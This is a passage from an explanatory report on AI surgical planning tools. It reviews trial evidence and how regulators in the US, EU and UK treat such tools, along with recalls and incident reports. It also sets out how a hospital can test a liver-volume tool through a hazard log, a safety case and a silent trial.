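| 500 patients chosen by surgeons | 56 | 22.4% |
| 500 patients chosen with the model | 70 | 21.0% |
| Everyone | 93 | 18.7% |

A before-and-after study compares the first row with the third and finds a fall of 7 percentage points. Surgeons could have achieved 5.6 of those points without the model, so the model adds only 1.4. A hospital with the resources to give every patient the extra care would prevent more complications than either method of selection, but it would also treat many patients who did not need it.

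The randomised AIDPRO-CRC trial should help show what the model adds. In one group, surgeons use the model's prediction to assign patients to a care pathway. In the other, according to the trial's listing on Syfrah, experienced colorectal surgeons assess the risk themselves. MedPath's *AI-Driven Personalized Perioperative Management in Colorectal Cancer* describes an unusual safeguard against biased reporting. Before the investigators learn which group is which, the lead investigator must write two versions of the abstract, one for a result favouring the AI and one for a result favouring the surgeons.

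This compares the second and third rows of the table. If the two groups do equally well, the extra care could still be worthwhile, because both groups can receive it. The trial would show only that surgeons did not need the model to decide who should get it.

A trial could easily miss a small benefit from the model. FindATrial's *AI-assisted risk-guided perioperative care for colorectal cancer surgery* gives a planned size of 1,200 patients. With 600 in each group, a trial has an 80% chance of detecting a difference in severe complications of slightly more than 6 percentage points. To have the same chance of detecting the 1.4-point difference in the example, it would need about 13,600 patients in each group. The trial also records other outcomes, including whether patients recover in time for their planned chemotherapy or radiotherapy, and some of these might show a difference sooner.

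### Trials of AI planning in hip replacement

The most direct trials of AI planning are in hip replacement, where they have found real advantages, mostly in surrogate outcomes. *Accuracy of AI-Assisted Methods in Preoperative Templating* (Al-Zubaidi, Alzuabidi and colleagues, 2025) combined nine Chinese studies, including three prospective randomised trials, with 1,049 patients in total. As in the other reviews of hip templating, AI planning predicted the exact implant size more often, and operations were 9.2 minutes shorter on average.

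One study had a large influence on the average time saved. Its operations took 43 minutes with AI planning and 68 minutes without it, and it was the only study in which surgeons reached the joint from the front. When the reviewers left it out, the average saving fell to 4.35 minutes.

The most recent of the randomised trials, by Zheng and colleagues (2025), was too small to establish much on its own. Surgeons used the exact cup size planned in 22 of 29 patients with AI planning and 12 of 27 with conventional planning. Operations took 95 minutes with AI and 100 minutes without it, but the times varied enough that AI could plausibly save as much as 16 minutes or add as much as 6.

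Patients may not benefit much from a better size prediction, because the surgeon tries out implants of different sizes during the operation and can correct a wrong prediction. A good prediction can save time and reduce the number of implants that staff have to prepare, but the patient may end up with the same implant either way. Al-Zubaidi and colleagues suggest that greater precision could lead to fewer complications and repeat operations, but their analysis did not include those outcomes. They recommend that future trials measure patient satisfaction and how long implants last.

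The comparison also does not show how much of the advantage comes from AI and how much from using a 3D CT scan instead of a flat X-ray. In one of the randomised trials, by Huo and colleagues (2021), surgeons also planned from 3D models without AI. Those plans did not differ significantly in accuracy from the software's, but the software was 28.1 minutes faster. This suggests that much of the gain in accuracy comes from the CT scan, while AI makes 3D planning fast enough for routine use.

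A trial of AI planning for cases like the liver patient's would also have to separate the effect of the AI from the effect of having a 3D model. Comparing patients who had an AI-generated 3D model with patients who had only ordinary CT images could show whether the AI and the model together helped. To learn what the AI added, the investigators would need to give the second group a 3D model that staff had made by hand from the same kind of scan. They would then have to count liver failure, cancer left behind and deaths in both groups, and record how long each method took.

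### Every implant in the safe zone, and three dislocations

Some patients do badly even when a surrogate measure, such as implant position, looks perfect. In *A study on the feasibility and initial outcomes* (2026), Zhu, Xia and colleagues used AI to plan repeat hip replacements in 38 patients (39 hips). All 39 implants ended up in the "safe zone", a range of cup angles that surgeons target to reduce the risk of dislocation, but three of the hips dislocated within two months.

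Dislocations occurred in 7.7% of the hips, with a plausible range of about 3% to 20%, even though the operations would have counted as a complete success if judged only by X-ray. Dislocation also depends on things that the cup angles do not measure, such as the strength of the muscles around the joint.

The safe-zone result is also weaker evidence for the AI than it appears. According to the paper, surgeons replaced the cup in only 20 of the 39 hips. In the other 19, they kept the existing cup, so the new plan could not have determined its position.

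The average hip function score rose from 33 out of 100 before surgery to 83 six months later. But patients usually have a repeat operation because the old implant has failed, and replacing it should help however the surgeon plans the operation. The study had no comparison group, so it cannot show how much the AI contributed. Its conclusion that AI "makes complex revision surgeries simple" is much stronger than this evidence supports.

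### What a study of 22 patients cannot settle

A comparison group helps only if its patients are like those treated with the tool. *Artificial intelligence-assisted three-dimensional preoperative planning with patient-specific cutting guides versus conventional planning* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of doing knee replacements at one Chinese hospital. Eleven patients had AI-assisted planning and 3D-printed guides that fitted their bones and showed the surgeon where to cut. Another 11 had conventional planning and instruments.

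| Median result | AI planning and guides | Conventional |
|---|---|---|
| Leg's deviation from straight before surgery | 17° | 9° |
| Leg's deviation from straight after surgery | 3° | 2° |
| Function score before surgery (out of 100) | 60 | 65 |
| Function score at two months | 80 | 55 |
| Function score at six months | 80 | 70 |

The difference in function at two months is large and unlikely to be due to chance alone, but it has several possible causes, and the study cannot separate them.

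The surgeon influenced who received which treatment. Patients with more severe deformities were more likely to be offered AI planning, so the AI group's legs were less straight before surgery. Such patients might recover more slowly because their operations are harder, or improve more because they have more to gain. Nobody can tell from 22 patients which effect was stronger, or whether the groups also differed in ways the researchers did not record.

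The hospital also introduced the AI plan and the printed guides at the same time. If the better function came from the treatment, either or both might have caused it. The surgical team might also have prepared more carefully because it spent longer studying each case.

Expectations may also have affected the results. The staff who assessed the patients did not know which treatment each had received, but the patients had discussed the options with their surgeon beforehand. A patient who knows that the hospital made a guide especially for their knee may try harder in rehabilitation or give more favourable answers.

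Better alignment does not obviously explain the 25-point difference in function. In each group, 5 of the 11 legs were still more than 3° from straight after surgery. The two methods may still differ in how well they align legs, because the confidence interval for the difference between the groups extends 36 percentage points in either direction. The shin components were placed more accurately in the AI group, with a median error of 0.4° instead of 0.9°, but half a degree seems unlikely to have caused such a large difference in function.

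The study compared many outcomes without correcting for the number of tests. If researchers make 20 independent comparisons between treatments that do not differ, they have a 64% chance of finding at least one "significant" difference. This is a serious concern for the weaker results, such as a 2-point difference in symptoms at six months. Liu and colleagues say that their findings are preliminary and need confirmation in larger randomised or well-matched studies.

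RACER-Knee found better alignment but no better function. In this study, patients had better function even though their overall alignment was no better. RACER-Knee, the randomised trial, is much stronger evidence, but neither result supports using alignment alone to judge whether a planning tool helps patients. The table compares the surgical studies.

| What researchers tested | Design | Surrogate result | Patient outcome |
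|---|---|---|---|
| Robotic arm for knee replacement (RACER-Knee) | Randomised trial, 339 patients | Gap between planned and achieved alignment: 2.0° against 2.8° | Joint score at one year: 49.2 against 50.2 |
| Remote advice during anaesthesia (TECTONICS) | Randomised trial, 71,927 patients | No significant difference in measures such as low blood pressure | Deaths within 30 days: 1.8% in both groups |
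| Risk model linked to bundles of care (Danish programme) | Before-and-after comparison, 194 patients in the programme | None needed, because the study counted complications | Severe complications: 19.1% against 28.0% |
| AI planning for hip replacement (Al-Zubaidi and colleagues) | Meta-analysis of nine studies, three of them prospective randomised trials | More exact size matches; operations 4 to 9 minutes shorter | Not analysed |
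| AI planning for repeat hip replacement (Zhu and colleagues) | 39 hips, no comparison group | All cups in the safe zone | 3 dislocations |
| AI planning and printed guides for knee replacement (Liu and colleagues) | Non-randomised comparison, 22 patients | More than 3° from straight: 5 of 11 in both groups | Function score at six months: 80 against 70 |

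## What do regulators check, and what has gone wrong after clearance?

Companies usually need a regulator's permission to sell surgical planning software. In the United States the regulator is the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which authorises nearly all AI devices through a route called 510(k) clearance. The company must show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to a predicate, a device already legally on sale. Both must have the same intended use, meaning the purpose, patients, inputs and users for which the device is authorised. If the new device works differently, the difference must not raise new kinds of safety questions, and the company must show that the device is as safe and effective as the predicate.

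Clearance therefore depends on comparing a device with an earlier one, called the predicate, rather than comparing two groups of patients. A planning tool can be equivalent to a predicate that never made anyone's operation safer. Clearance does not require companies to test a device prospectively in people, as Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) point out in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*.

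The FDA also has stricter routes. *Regulating Digital Surgery to Balance Safety and Innovation*, a draft paper by Guzman, Marwaha and colleagues, describes De Novo classification, for new kinds of device with low to moderate risk, and premarket approval, for high-risk devices. Premarket approval is rare for AI surgical tools.

### What evidence do planning tools submit?

Most of the evidence comes from bench testing, in which the company runs the software on stored scans and compares the output with experts' outlines. One example is RUS, a set of programs that includes one for planning stomach surgery. According to a summary of the submission by Innolitics, a consultancy that republishes FDA records, the company tested RUS on 60 CT scans that it had not used for training. The Dice score for organs was 0.927, just above the target of 0.920.

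A second example is close to the liver case. Innolitics' *MeVis Liver Suite* describes software that the FDA cleared in October 2023 for measuring livers and planning liver surgery. Its legal category is "computed tomography x-ray system" because its predicate was in that category. The liver outlines had a Dice score above 0.85 and a boundary error below 2 mm over 95% of the surface, and three surgeons and radiologists rated the results. None of these figures measures how often the software would wrongly place a patient above or below the minimum remnant.

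The intended use matters more for this patient than the scores do. The FDA cleared the software for people with cancer as well as for liver donors, but it restricted the AI outlining to CT scans of potential living donors with healthy livers. For a patient with colorectal metastases, staff are supposed to outline the liver by hand. A hospital could easily miss this restriction if it knew only that the product used AI and was cleared for cancer patients. Doctors may generally use a device outside its authorised use, but the bench tests on healthy livers would then be little evidence of how well the AI outlines a liver with tumours and damage from chemotherapy.

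### One clearance in detail: ARVIS Shoulder

ARVIS Shoulder is a system for planning and guiding shoulder replacements. Its planning software builds a 3D model of the patient's bones from a CT scan, and AI outlines the bones and marks landmarks on them. The surgeon places a virtual implant in the model. During the operation, the surgeon wears a headset that displays the plan and tracks the instruments.

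The FDA cleared a new version of ARVIS Shoulder on 13 January 2025, three weeks after receiving the application. The application was a "Special" 510(k), according to FDA records, a type meant for companies that modify their own devices. The predicate was an earlier version of the system, and the main change was added support for shoulder implants from another company, Lima.

The summary published by the FDA (2025) states that the AI and its data had not changed since the original submission. The developers had randomly split 300 expert-labelled CT scans, each from a different candidate for shoulder replacement, into 240 for training and 60 for testing. The training patients were 36 to 89 years old, with an average age of 70, and 54% were women. The only performance testing listed for the new version is "software verification and validation", which checks that the program meets its specification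 and its users' needs. The company did not have to do any clinical testing.

The table compares this summary with what a surgeon might want to know.

| Question | Evidence in the summary |
|---|---|
| Does the new version work with the added implants? | Yes, the company checked compatibility with established methods |
| Does it track instruments as accurately as before? | Yes, the technology and accuracy are the same |
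| How often does the AI misplace a landmark? | No figure |
| Does the AI work at hospitals that supplied no training scans? | No result; the test scans were a random part of the same collection |
| Do patients have better shoulders or fewer complications? | No clinical testing |

The random split makes this an internal test. Even if the AI had made no serious errors on the 60 test scans, its true error rate could have been as high as 5%.

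The FDA had to decide whether adding some implants made ARVIS worse than its previous version, and the evidence is reasonable for that question. A new clinical trial for each added implant would delay useful changes and probably reveal little. But the summary's conclusion that the system is "as safe, effective, and performs as well as its predicate" only compares it with the earlier version, and does not establish that patients do better with ARVIS than with ordinary planning.

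How much evidence planning software should need is debatable. Guzman and colleagues place basic surgical planning software without real-time guidance in their lowest risk group, alongside training simulators, and propose a simpler route to market for it. They argue that guidance during an operation leads directly to irreversible actions, whereas people have more chance to catch errors in planning or training. This distinction is fair, but it depends on someone catching the errors. If the software overestimates how much liver will remain and the surgeon accepts the figure, a flawless operation may still leave the patient with too little liver.

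### What happens when the software changes?

Clearance applies to a device as the company described it, and companies update software often. Some changes need a new 510(k). Even when they don't, the FDA's quality rules require the company to review, approve and document design changes.

A predetermined change control plan lets a company get permission for certain future updates in advance. According to Guzman and colleagues, the company uses the plan to describe the modifications it intends to make, set out how it will test them and what results they must achieve, and assess their benefits and risks. If an update stays within the plan and passes the tests, the company can release it without another submission.

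For example, the maker of a liver segmentation tool might plan to retrain its network on images from new scanners. It could promise to test each version on the same 300 livers and release it only if the tool misjudges whether the remnant would meet the patient's minimum volume in no more than six cases. The maker would also have to consider whether retraining could make the tool worse on images from older scanners. Extending the tool from healthy donors to patients with metastases would normally require a new submission because it would change the intended use.

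How well the plan protects patients depends on its acceptance criteria. If the company in this example had promised only to maintain the average Dice score, an update could raise that score from 0.960 to 0.965 while doubling the number of patients on the wrong side of the minimum.

ARVIS Shoulder's clearance in January 2025 did not include such a plan. Eight months later, the manufacturer recalled version V2025.1.2 of the planning software. FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall ARVIS* (2025) lists the cause as "software change control". A complaint had revealed a problem that could misalign the implant or reduce the patient's range of motion. The manufacturer quarantined the affected plans as unsuitable for clinical use and asked surgeons to replan upcoming cases.

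It also returned the system "to the specification of the most recently cleared device". This implies that the software in use differed from the version the FDA had cleared, so evidence about the cleared version might not have applied to it. The recall entry contains no technical description of the fault, so it is unclear whether the fault was in the AI or another part of the program. The entry lists no injuries and does not give the number of patients whose surgeons had already used an affected plan.

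The second recall, in July 2026, involved the headset. It concerns navigation during surgery rather than planning, but it shows how a correct plan can be carried out incorrectly. The table gives the details from the first entry and from FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall Kico Knee Innovation* (2026).

| | Planning software, September 2025 | Navigation headset, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fault | Unspecified problem in the AI planning software | Image may appear tilted because a sensor's calibration has changed |
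| Recorded risk | Misaligned implant, reduced range of motion | No specific injury named |
| Cause, according to the FDA | Software change control | Device design |
| Remedy | Quarantine affected plans, restore the cleared specification, plan again | Stop using it for hips; check units before knee and shoulder operations and return any with a tilted image |
| Number affected | 21 systems | 78 devices |

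Both are Class II recalls, which cover faults that could cause temporary or reversible harm, or are unlikely to cause serious harm. Both were still open in the FDA's entries, and the FDA can revise the recorded cause until a recall ends.

The first recall also shows the system working to some extent. After a complaint, the manufacturer withdrew the plans and the FDA published the recall. But the company's own checks on changes had failed to stop the fault, and the software was already in use when the complaint revealed it.

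### Which tools does the FDA leave alone?

Some decision-support software is not legally a medical device in the United States, so its developers need no clearance. Under a law called the 21st Century Cures Act, it has to meet four criteria:

- It does not analyse medical images, or signals such as the electrical trace of a heartbeat.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as test results, written reports or guidelines.
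- It supports or makes recommendations to a health professional, not a patient.
- It enables the professional to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that they don't have to rely mainly on the software.

The FDA revised its interpretation of these criteria on 6 January 2026 and issued a corrected version on 29 January. According to the law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the main change concerns software that gives a single recommendation instead of a list of options. The FDA had previously objected to such software. Under a policy of "enforcement discretion", it now does not intend to enforce the rules for devices if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. Critics had argued that the 2022 version added conditions that were not in the law and held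 back useful software.

These examples from FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) are relevant to surgery:

| What the software does | FDA's position |
|---|---|
| Estimates the risk of death and complications 90 days and one year after a lung transplant, using clinical facts and published evidence | Does not intend to enforce device rules |
| Makes the same estimate, but also analyses medical images | Regulates it as a device |
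| Predicts death during the operation or hospital stay from near real-time measurements, to guide immediate action | Regulates it as a device |
| Recommends either conservative care or a spine surgeon for a patient with chronic low back pain | Does not intend to enforce device rules |
| Does the same for acute back pain after an injury | Regulates it as a device |
| Builds 3D models from CT scans for planning orthopaedic surgery | Regulates it as a device |

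On this reasoning, the ACS NSQIP calculator would probably not count as a device when a team uses it to plan a non-urgent operation. It works from facts that a surgeon types in, much like the transplant example. POTTER also works from typed facts, but it is for emergency surgery. The FDA thinks clinicians making urgent decisions are unlikely to have time to review the basis for a recommendation, so POTTER could count as a device.

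Whether software counts as a device depends largely on its inputs and on how well the basis for its output is explained, and much less on how much harm an error could do. Software that measures the liver remnant from a CT scan is a device. A separate program that takes the 32% figure from a radiologist's written report, checks the patient's chemotherapy history and lists the options in a guideline might not be a device, even though an error in either could lead to an unsafe operation on the same patient.

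Accuracy also doesn't determine whether a tool counts as a device. The guidance describes a tool, trained on 100,000 cases from ten sites, that suggests follow-up after a mammogram. It counts as a device because clinicians cannot see exactly which information it uses, how its developers separated the training and test data, or which factors influenced a recommendation. A less accurate tool could be exempt if it disclosed this information.

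Exemption therefore does not mean that the FDA has found a tool safe. The hospital may be the first organisation outside the developer to check it. ACS NSQIP predicted far fewer cases of pneumonia than doctors in Istanbul diagnosed, and the four exemption criteria would not have revealed this discrepancy.

The fourth criterion also assumes that clinicians who can review a recommendation will not rely on it too heavily. The FDA recognises the danger of automation bias and says it increases when a decision is urgent. But the radiologists in the Milan experiment often followed wrong recommendations even with the original mammograms in front of them. The guidance says developers may sometimes need to test usability. These tests would support the assumption better if developers observed how clinicians respond to wrong advice.

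### The rules in Europe and Britain

In the European Union, planning software is usually a medical device under the Medical Device Regulation of 2017. Software that informs decisions about treatment is in at least class IIa, the second lowest of four risk classes. It moves to class IIb if those decisions could lead to a serious decline in health or to a surgical intervention, and to class III if they could cause death or irreversible harm. For all three classes, an independent organisation called a notified body must assess the manufacturer's evidence before the product can carry the CE mark. The manufacturer must evaluate clinical evidence, but for many devices this can come from published studies or from an equivalent product, so a tool can carry the mark without anyone having run a trial of it.

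The EU's AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" systems, including risk management, data quality and human oversight. AI that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, is high-risk if a notified body has to assess the device. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, a July 2026 article in The National Law Review, reports that the deadline has moved to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws, which include medical devices. The new deadline for uses that the Act itself lists, such as triage of emergency patients, is 2 December 2027. Planning software must already comply with the device regulation.

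The 2028 date may not be final, because in December 2025 the European Commission proposed moving medical devices to a part of the AI Act whose high-risk duties do not apply directly to products.

The United Kingdom has no equivalent of the AI Act. In Great Britain, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency regulates planning software under the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, which put much stand-alone software in the lowest risk class. Manufacturers of devices in that class declare their own compliance. Great Britain also accepts many devices with a CE mark, so hospitals there may use software that a European notified body has assessed. Since June 2025, manufacturers have had stronger duties to monitor their devices and report serious incidents. Northern Ireland follows the EU's device rules.

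### TruDi: more reports, but no rate

The most widely reported case of possible harm from surgical AI involves a navigation tool rather than a planning tool. The TruDi Navigation System shows surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head during sinus operations. Its AI identifies parts of the anatomy and calculates the shortest valid path between two points the surgeon chooses. Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, added machine learning in 2021, about three years after the system went on sale.

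Until then, the FDA had received unconfirmed reports of seven malfunctions and one injury, according to Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026). Afterwards, it received at least 100 unconfirmed reports of malfunctions and adverse events. At least 10 people were injured between late 2021 and November 2025. In most of these cases, the system allegedly misinformed surgeons about where their instruments were. Fluid from around the brain reportedly leaked from one patient's nose, a surgeon reportedly punctured the base of another patient's skull, and two patients allegedly had strokes after damage to a major artery.

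Both stroke patients have sued in Texas. One lawsuit alleges that Acclarent set a goal of only 80% accuracy for some of the new technology before adding it to TruDi. Acclarent denies the allegations in both suits, and Reuters could not verify them. Neither suit had been decided when Reuters published its article. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, says there is "no credible evidence" that the navigation system or its AI caused any of the alleged injuries. It argues that the reports show only that surgeons were using TruDi when something went wrong.

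The reports do not give a rate of harm, because nobody has published the number of operations in each period. Reports rose from fewer than three a year before the change (eight in about three years) to 25 a year afterwards (100 in about four years). Suppose surgeons used the system in 4,000 operations before the change and 50,000 afterwards. The rate of reports would be 0.2% in both periods, and wider use would explain the whole increase. If they used it in only 8,000 operations afterwards, the rate would have risen to 1.25%, about six times as high.

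Even a real increase would not show that the AI was responsible. The company may have changed other parts of the system, or surgeons may have started using it for harder operations. Publicity and lawsuits can also prompt people to report events they would once have ignored. Investigators could learn more by comparing where the system showed the instrument with where it actually was in each case, using both versions of the software.

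The TruDi system may still have contributed to the injuries. A surgeon who uses it has good reason to ask the manufacturer how many operations it has been used in, what the software displayed when patients were injured, and what the company has changed since.

### What do incident and recall counts show?

FDA incident reports often lack detail, and several can describe the same event. Reuters found at least 1,401 reports from 2021 to October 2025 about devices on the FDA's list of AI products, of which at least 115 mentioned software, algorithms or programming. Some of the other reports may concern a broken cable or a fault that nobody traced. In 16 reports, Medtronic's AI-assisted heart monitors allegedly missed abnormal rhythms or pauses. The company reviewed them and concluded that the device had missed only one, and that data display problems caused some of the other reports. This is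 the manufacturer's own account, but it shows how much the number of reports can differ from the number of AI errors.

Recalls are better documented, because a manufacturer has acknowledged a problem and the FDA records a cause. Lee and colleagues matched 950 AI devices to the FDA's recall database in November 2024. Sixty of the devices (6.3%) had been recalled, in 182 recall events. Errors in diagnosis or measurement accounted for 109 of these events. The study covered AI devices in all specialties, so it does not give a recall rate for surgical planning tools.

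Of the 182 recall events, 79 (43%) occurred within a year of clearance, which Lee and colleagues describe as about double the rate for all 510(k) devices. This comparison concerns how early devices were recalled, not how many were recalled, so Reuters' description of it as "about twice the recall rate" of similar devices is easy to misread.

The share of recalls that came early can also mislead, because the FDA had cleared many of the AI devices too recently for late recalls to have happened. If it had cleared every device within the past year, all recalls would have been early, however reliable the devices were. A few devices also had many recalls each. An estimated 96.6% of devices had no recall in their first year, so only about 32 devices produced the 79 early recalls. The percentage of devices without a recall is more useful to a hospital, because the method used to estimate it allows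 for different lengths of follow-up. By five years, it had fallen to 91.8%.

Lee and colleagues also found that devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7), after adjusting for company type, clearance year and specialty. They propose that the FDA require prospective testing, or grant clearances that expire unless the company supplies confirming data.

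A later study found weaker evidence for this link. Ren, Fraser and Caiani (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, followed 903 devices up to August 2024, and 43 were recalled. Devices with missing information about clinical studies had a recall hazard (the rate of recall over time) 1.39 times that of devices with published studies. But the interval ran from 0.84 to 3.52, so the data are compatible with no difference or a slightly lower hazard. The paper's conclusion that missing information "was associated with a higher chance of recall" is firmer than this result allows.

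Better evidence before clearance might still prevent recalls, but neither study can show that it does. Companies that run clinical studies may also write better software or make simpler products. A recall can also be a sign of good monitoring, since a company that never looks for faults has less reason to recall anything.

The FDA's capacity to find problems before clearance may also have shrunk. Reuters reports that about 15 of the 40 AI scientists in a key FDA unit were laid off or left in early 2025, and two former employees said the workload of some reviewers had nearly doubled. A spokesperson for the US health department said the FDA still applies the same rigorous standards to AI devices and continues to recruit.

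Planning errors are probably harder to find in these databases than navigation errors. When a surgeon punctures an artery while following a display, the connection between the injury and the display is obvious enough for someone to report. If software misses a small tumour in the liver, the surgeon may complete the planned operation without trouble. When the tumour appears on a scan months later, the team is likely to record it as a recurrence. Nobody files a report about the software unless someone compares the original scan with the plan.

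## What should a surgical team establish before relying on a tool?

Clearance does not tell a hospital whether a planning tool is safe for its own patients, and incident databases probably miss many planning errors. The hospital therefore has to do some of the checking itself. A sensible order is:

1. Define the decision that the tool may influence.
2. Compare the tool's intended use with local patients, scanners and procedures.
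3. List the hazards.
4. Run a silent trial.
5. Test supervised use.
6. Set limits, a fallback and responsibilities.
7. Record who approved the tool, and for what.

The example below is an invented tool that outlines the liver on CT, draws the line between its two sides and reports the future liver remnant as a percentage.

### Which decision, and for which patients?

A team can test a tool only for a specific use, because "helps with liver planning" could mean almost anything. For example, the team could agree to use the tool's remnant percentage to decide whether a patient with colorectal metastases can go straight to a right hemihepatectomy or needs portal vein embolisation first, but not to use the tool to search for tumours or choose where to cut. Once the team has defined the decision, it knows which errors to look for.

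The team then compares the tool's intended use with the patients it treats, which it can do from its own records before paying for anything. Suppose a tool is intended for adults with liver tumours and no previous liver surgery, and needs portal-phase CT (taken while injected dye fills the liver's veins) with slices no thicker than 3 mm. Last year the hospital considered 50 patients for a right hemihepatectomy. Eleven had already had liver surgery, six had only an MRI scan, and three had a CT scan with thicker slices. The tool covers the other 30, so the team needs another method for 20 patients a year.

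The developer should be able to supply some of the evidence. In September 2025, the Joint Commission, the main accreditor of US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a group of health systems, companies and patient advocates, published *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare (RUAIH)*. It advises hospitals to ask how the developer tested the tool for its intended use and whether the developer will test or adjust it on a sample that represents the hospital. If the developer agrees, the hospital should choose the scans itself and withhold its own measurements until it has the tool's results.

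### The hazard log

A hazard log is a running record of the ways a tool could contribute to harm and what the team has done about each. Under NHS England's *Clinical Safety*, a set of requirements for software suppliers, the log must record each hazard's detection, risk evaluation, mitigation and monitoring. Updates must also be easy to track, with timestamps or version control.

NHS Digital's *Healthcare supplementary guidance for Assurance of Machine Learning* lists several methods for finding hazards. One of the simplest is a structured session of "what if" questions, and STPA can add unsafe interactions between parts that each work correctly. NHS Digital warns that engineers and safety staff are unlikely to identify the hazards properly on their own, so clinicians should take part. For the liver tool, part of the log might look like this:

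| What if... | Possible harm | Control | How to test the control |
|---|---|---|---|
| the line between the two sides is too far to the right? | The remnant looks large enough but isn't | A radiologist checks the line on the original scan | Practice cases with planted errors |
| the patient has had chemotherapy since the scan? | The team applies too low a minimum | The software gives no verdict until someone enters recent treatment | Enter a test patient with recent chemotherapy |
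| the software uses an old scan? | The plan no longer fits the patient | The report shows the scan date and blocks scans more than four weeks old | Submit an old scan in a test system |
| the tool fails the day before surgery? | A rushed measurement or a needless delay | Two named people can measure the liver by hand | A timed drill |
| the supplier updates the software? | The hospital's evidence no longer applies | The report shows the version number | Compare it with the approved version |

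Each entry also needs an owner and an estimate of how severe and how likely the harm is. A surgeon's check is a weak control on its own, because automation bias affects experienced clinicians too.

### A safety case for the liver tool

A safety case has a claim, evidence for it, and an argument for why the evidence supports the claim. The team should also write down which findings would defeat the claim before the silent trial starts, because the claim determines what the trial has to measure.

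"The tool is accurate" is a poor claim because it names no patients, no version and no acceptable rate of error. A better one for this hospital would be:

> The liver team can use the remnant percentage from version 4.1 of the tool to decide whether a patient with colorectal metastases needs embolisation before a right hemihepatectomy. The patient must have had no previous liver surgery and must have a good CT scan less than four weeks old. If the percentage is within three percentage points of the minimum that the patient needs, staff will measure the liver by hand. Among the other patients, the tool's figure will be on the wrong side of the minimum for no more than 3%.

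The three-point margin deals with small errors. Suppose the tool's errors follow a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, and patients' true remnants are spread evenly between 20% and 50%. If the minimum is 35%, the tool alone would put about 4% of patients on the wrong side of it. With the margin, staff would measure about a fifth of patients by hand, and the tool would misplace about 0.1%. Real tools also make occasional large errors, such as leaving out part of the liver. The margin does not catch these, so the team has to look for them during the silent trial.

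The claim depends on several other things being true:

| Supporting claim | Evidence | Finding that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Local patients and scans fall within the intended use | The manufacturer's specification and a year of local records | The specification limits AI outlining to healthy donors |
| The percentage is right often enough | The silent trial | More plan-changing errors than the team agreed to accept |
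| The team uses the right minimum | Test patients with recent chemotherapy | The software marks 32% as adequate after intensive chemotherapy |
| Staff notice bad outlines | Practice cases with planted errors | Radiologists accept most of the bad outlines |
| The hospital is using the version it tested | The version number on each report | An update that nobody announced |

The argument connects these rows to the claim. For example, the silent trial supports a claim about next year's patients only if their scans are like those in the trial. If the hospital buys a new scanner, the trial's results are still true, but they may no longer support the claim.

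The claim does not cover how well the remnant works or whether the surgeon knows about every tumour, so the team needs other evidence on both points. People who want the hospital to buy the tool may look mainly for evidence in its favour, so someone with no stake in the purchase should try to show that each row is wrong.

### Designing the silent trial

Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026), cited in the scoping review *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, found that healthcare has no formal guidance on how to run silent trials, and that researchers use different terms for them and report them in different ways. A surgical team therefore has to write its own protocol and finalize it before the first case.

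The trial should include consecutive cases, meaning every patient considered for the operation, in order. If staff choose the cases, they may favour clear scans. If the tool returns an answer too late or not at all, the team should record that as a result rather than drop the patient.

Two people then measure each liver by hand from the scan itself, without seeing the tool's output or each other's figures. If both figures are on the same side of the patient's minimum, the team uses their average as the reference standard. If they are on opposite sides, a third person measures the liver, and the team reports these cases separately because experts may not be able to settle them reliably.

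The main measure is the number of plan-changing errors, which here means cases in which the team would have relied on the tool's figure and that figure was on the wrong side of the patient's minimum. The team should record the direction of each error and also compare the measurement staff used in each patient's actual care with the reference. If routine measurement puts 6% of patients on the wrong side of their minimum, a tool that does so for 3% could be an improvement.

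The team needs separate results for patients with previous liver surgery and for poor scans. Zhu (2026), in *From Few-Shot Segmentation to Clinician-in-the-Loop Medical Image Analysis*, argues that a tool's confidence estimates become unreliable in unusual cases, such as altered anatomy after surgery or severe image artefacts. The team therefore can't rely on the software to flag these cases. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* recommends stress tests with difficult inputs, including severe metal artefact, before a tool moves beyond silent evaluation.

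The hypothetical tool isn't intended for patients with previous liver surgery, but the team should still run their scans through it in a silent trial, because someone will eventually submit one by mistake. The trial can show whether the software rejects such a scan or returns a plausible but wrong figure.

A silent trial can also reveal a danger to a patient who is about to have surgery. Suppose the tool estimates a remnant of 26% and the routine measurement is 36%. Before each operation, a person outside the treating team should compare the two figures and ask for a repeat hand measurement if they differ by more than, say, five points. That person should tell the surgeon only that the measurement needs repeating, so that the tool's output stays hidden. The team should record every request, because it changes the patient's care.

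The hospital may need permission for the trial. According to the orthopaedic guide, silent evaluations in the United States typically need review by an ethics board, which must also determine whether the software is a medical device. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes an NHS example from outside surgery. Hospital governance teams could approve the silent phase as a service evaluation because it did not change patients' care, and the results then went into the hospital's safety case.

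### What can 100 cases without an error show?

If the tool makes no plan-changing errors in 100 cases, the 95% upper bound on its error rate is 3%, which is just enough to support the claim. But passing such a test depends partly on luck. The table lists three possible pass rules for a trial of 100 cases.

| The tool passes if it makes | Upper bound if it only just passes | Chance that a tool with a 1% error rate passes | Chance that a tool with a 5% error rate passes |
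|---|---|---|---|
| No errors | 3.0% | 37% | 0.6% |
| At most one error | 4.7% | 74% | 4% |
| At most two errors | 6.2% | 92% | 12% |

The strictest rule rejects nearly every bad tool, but it also rejects a fairly good one almost two-thirds of the time. A team that finds this too strict can allow one error and either claim an upper bound of 5% or plan for 157 cases, which would keep the bound at 3%.

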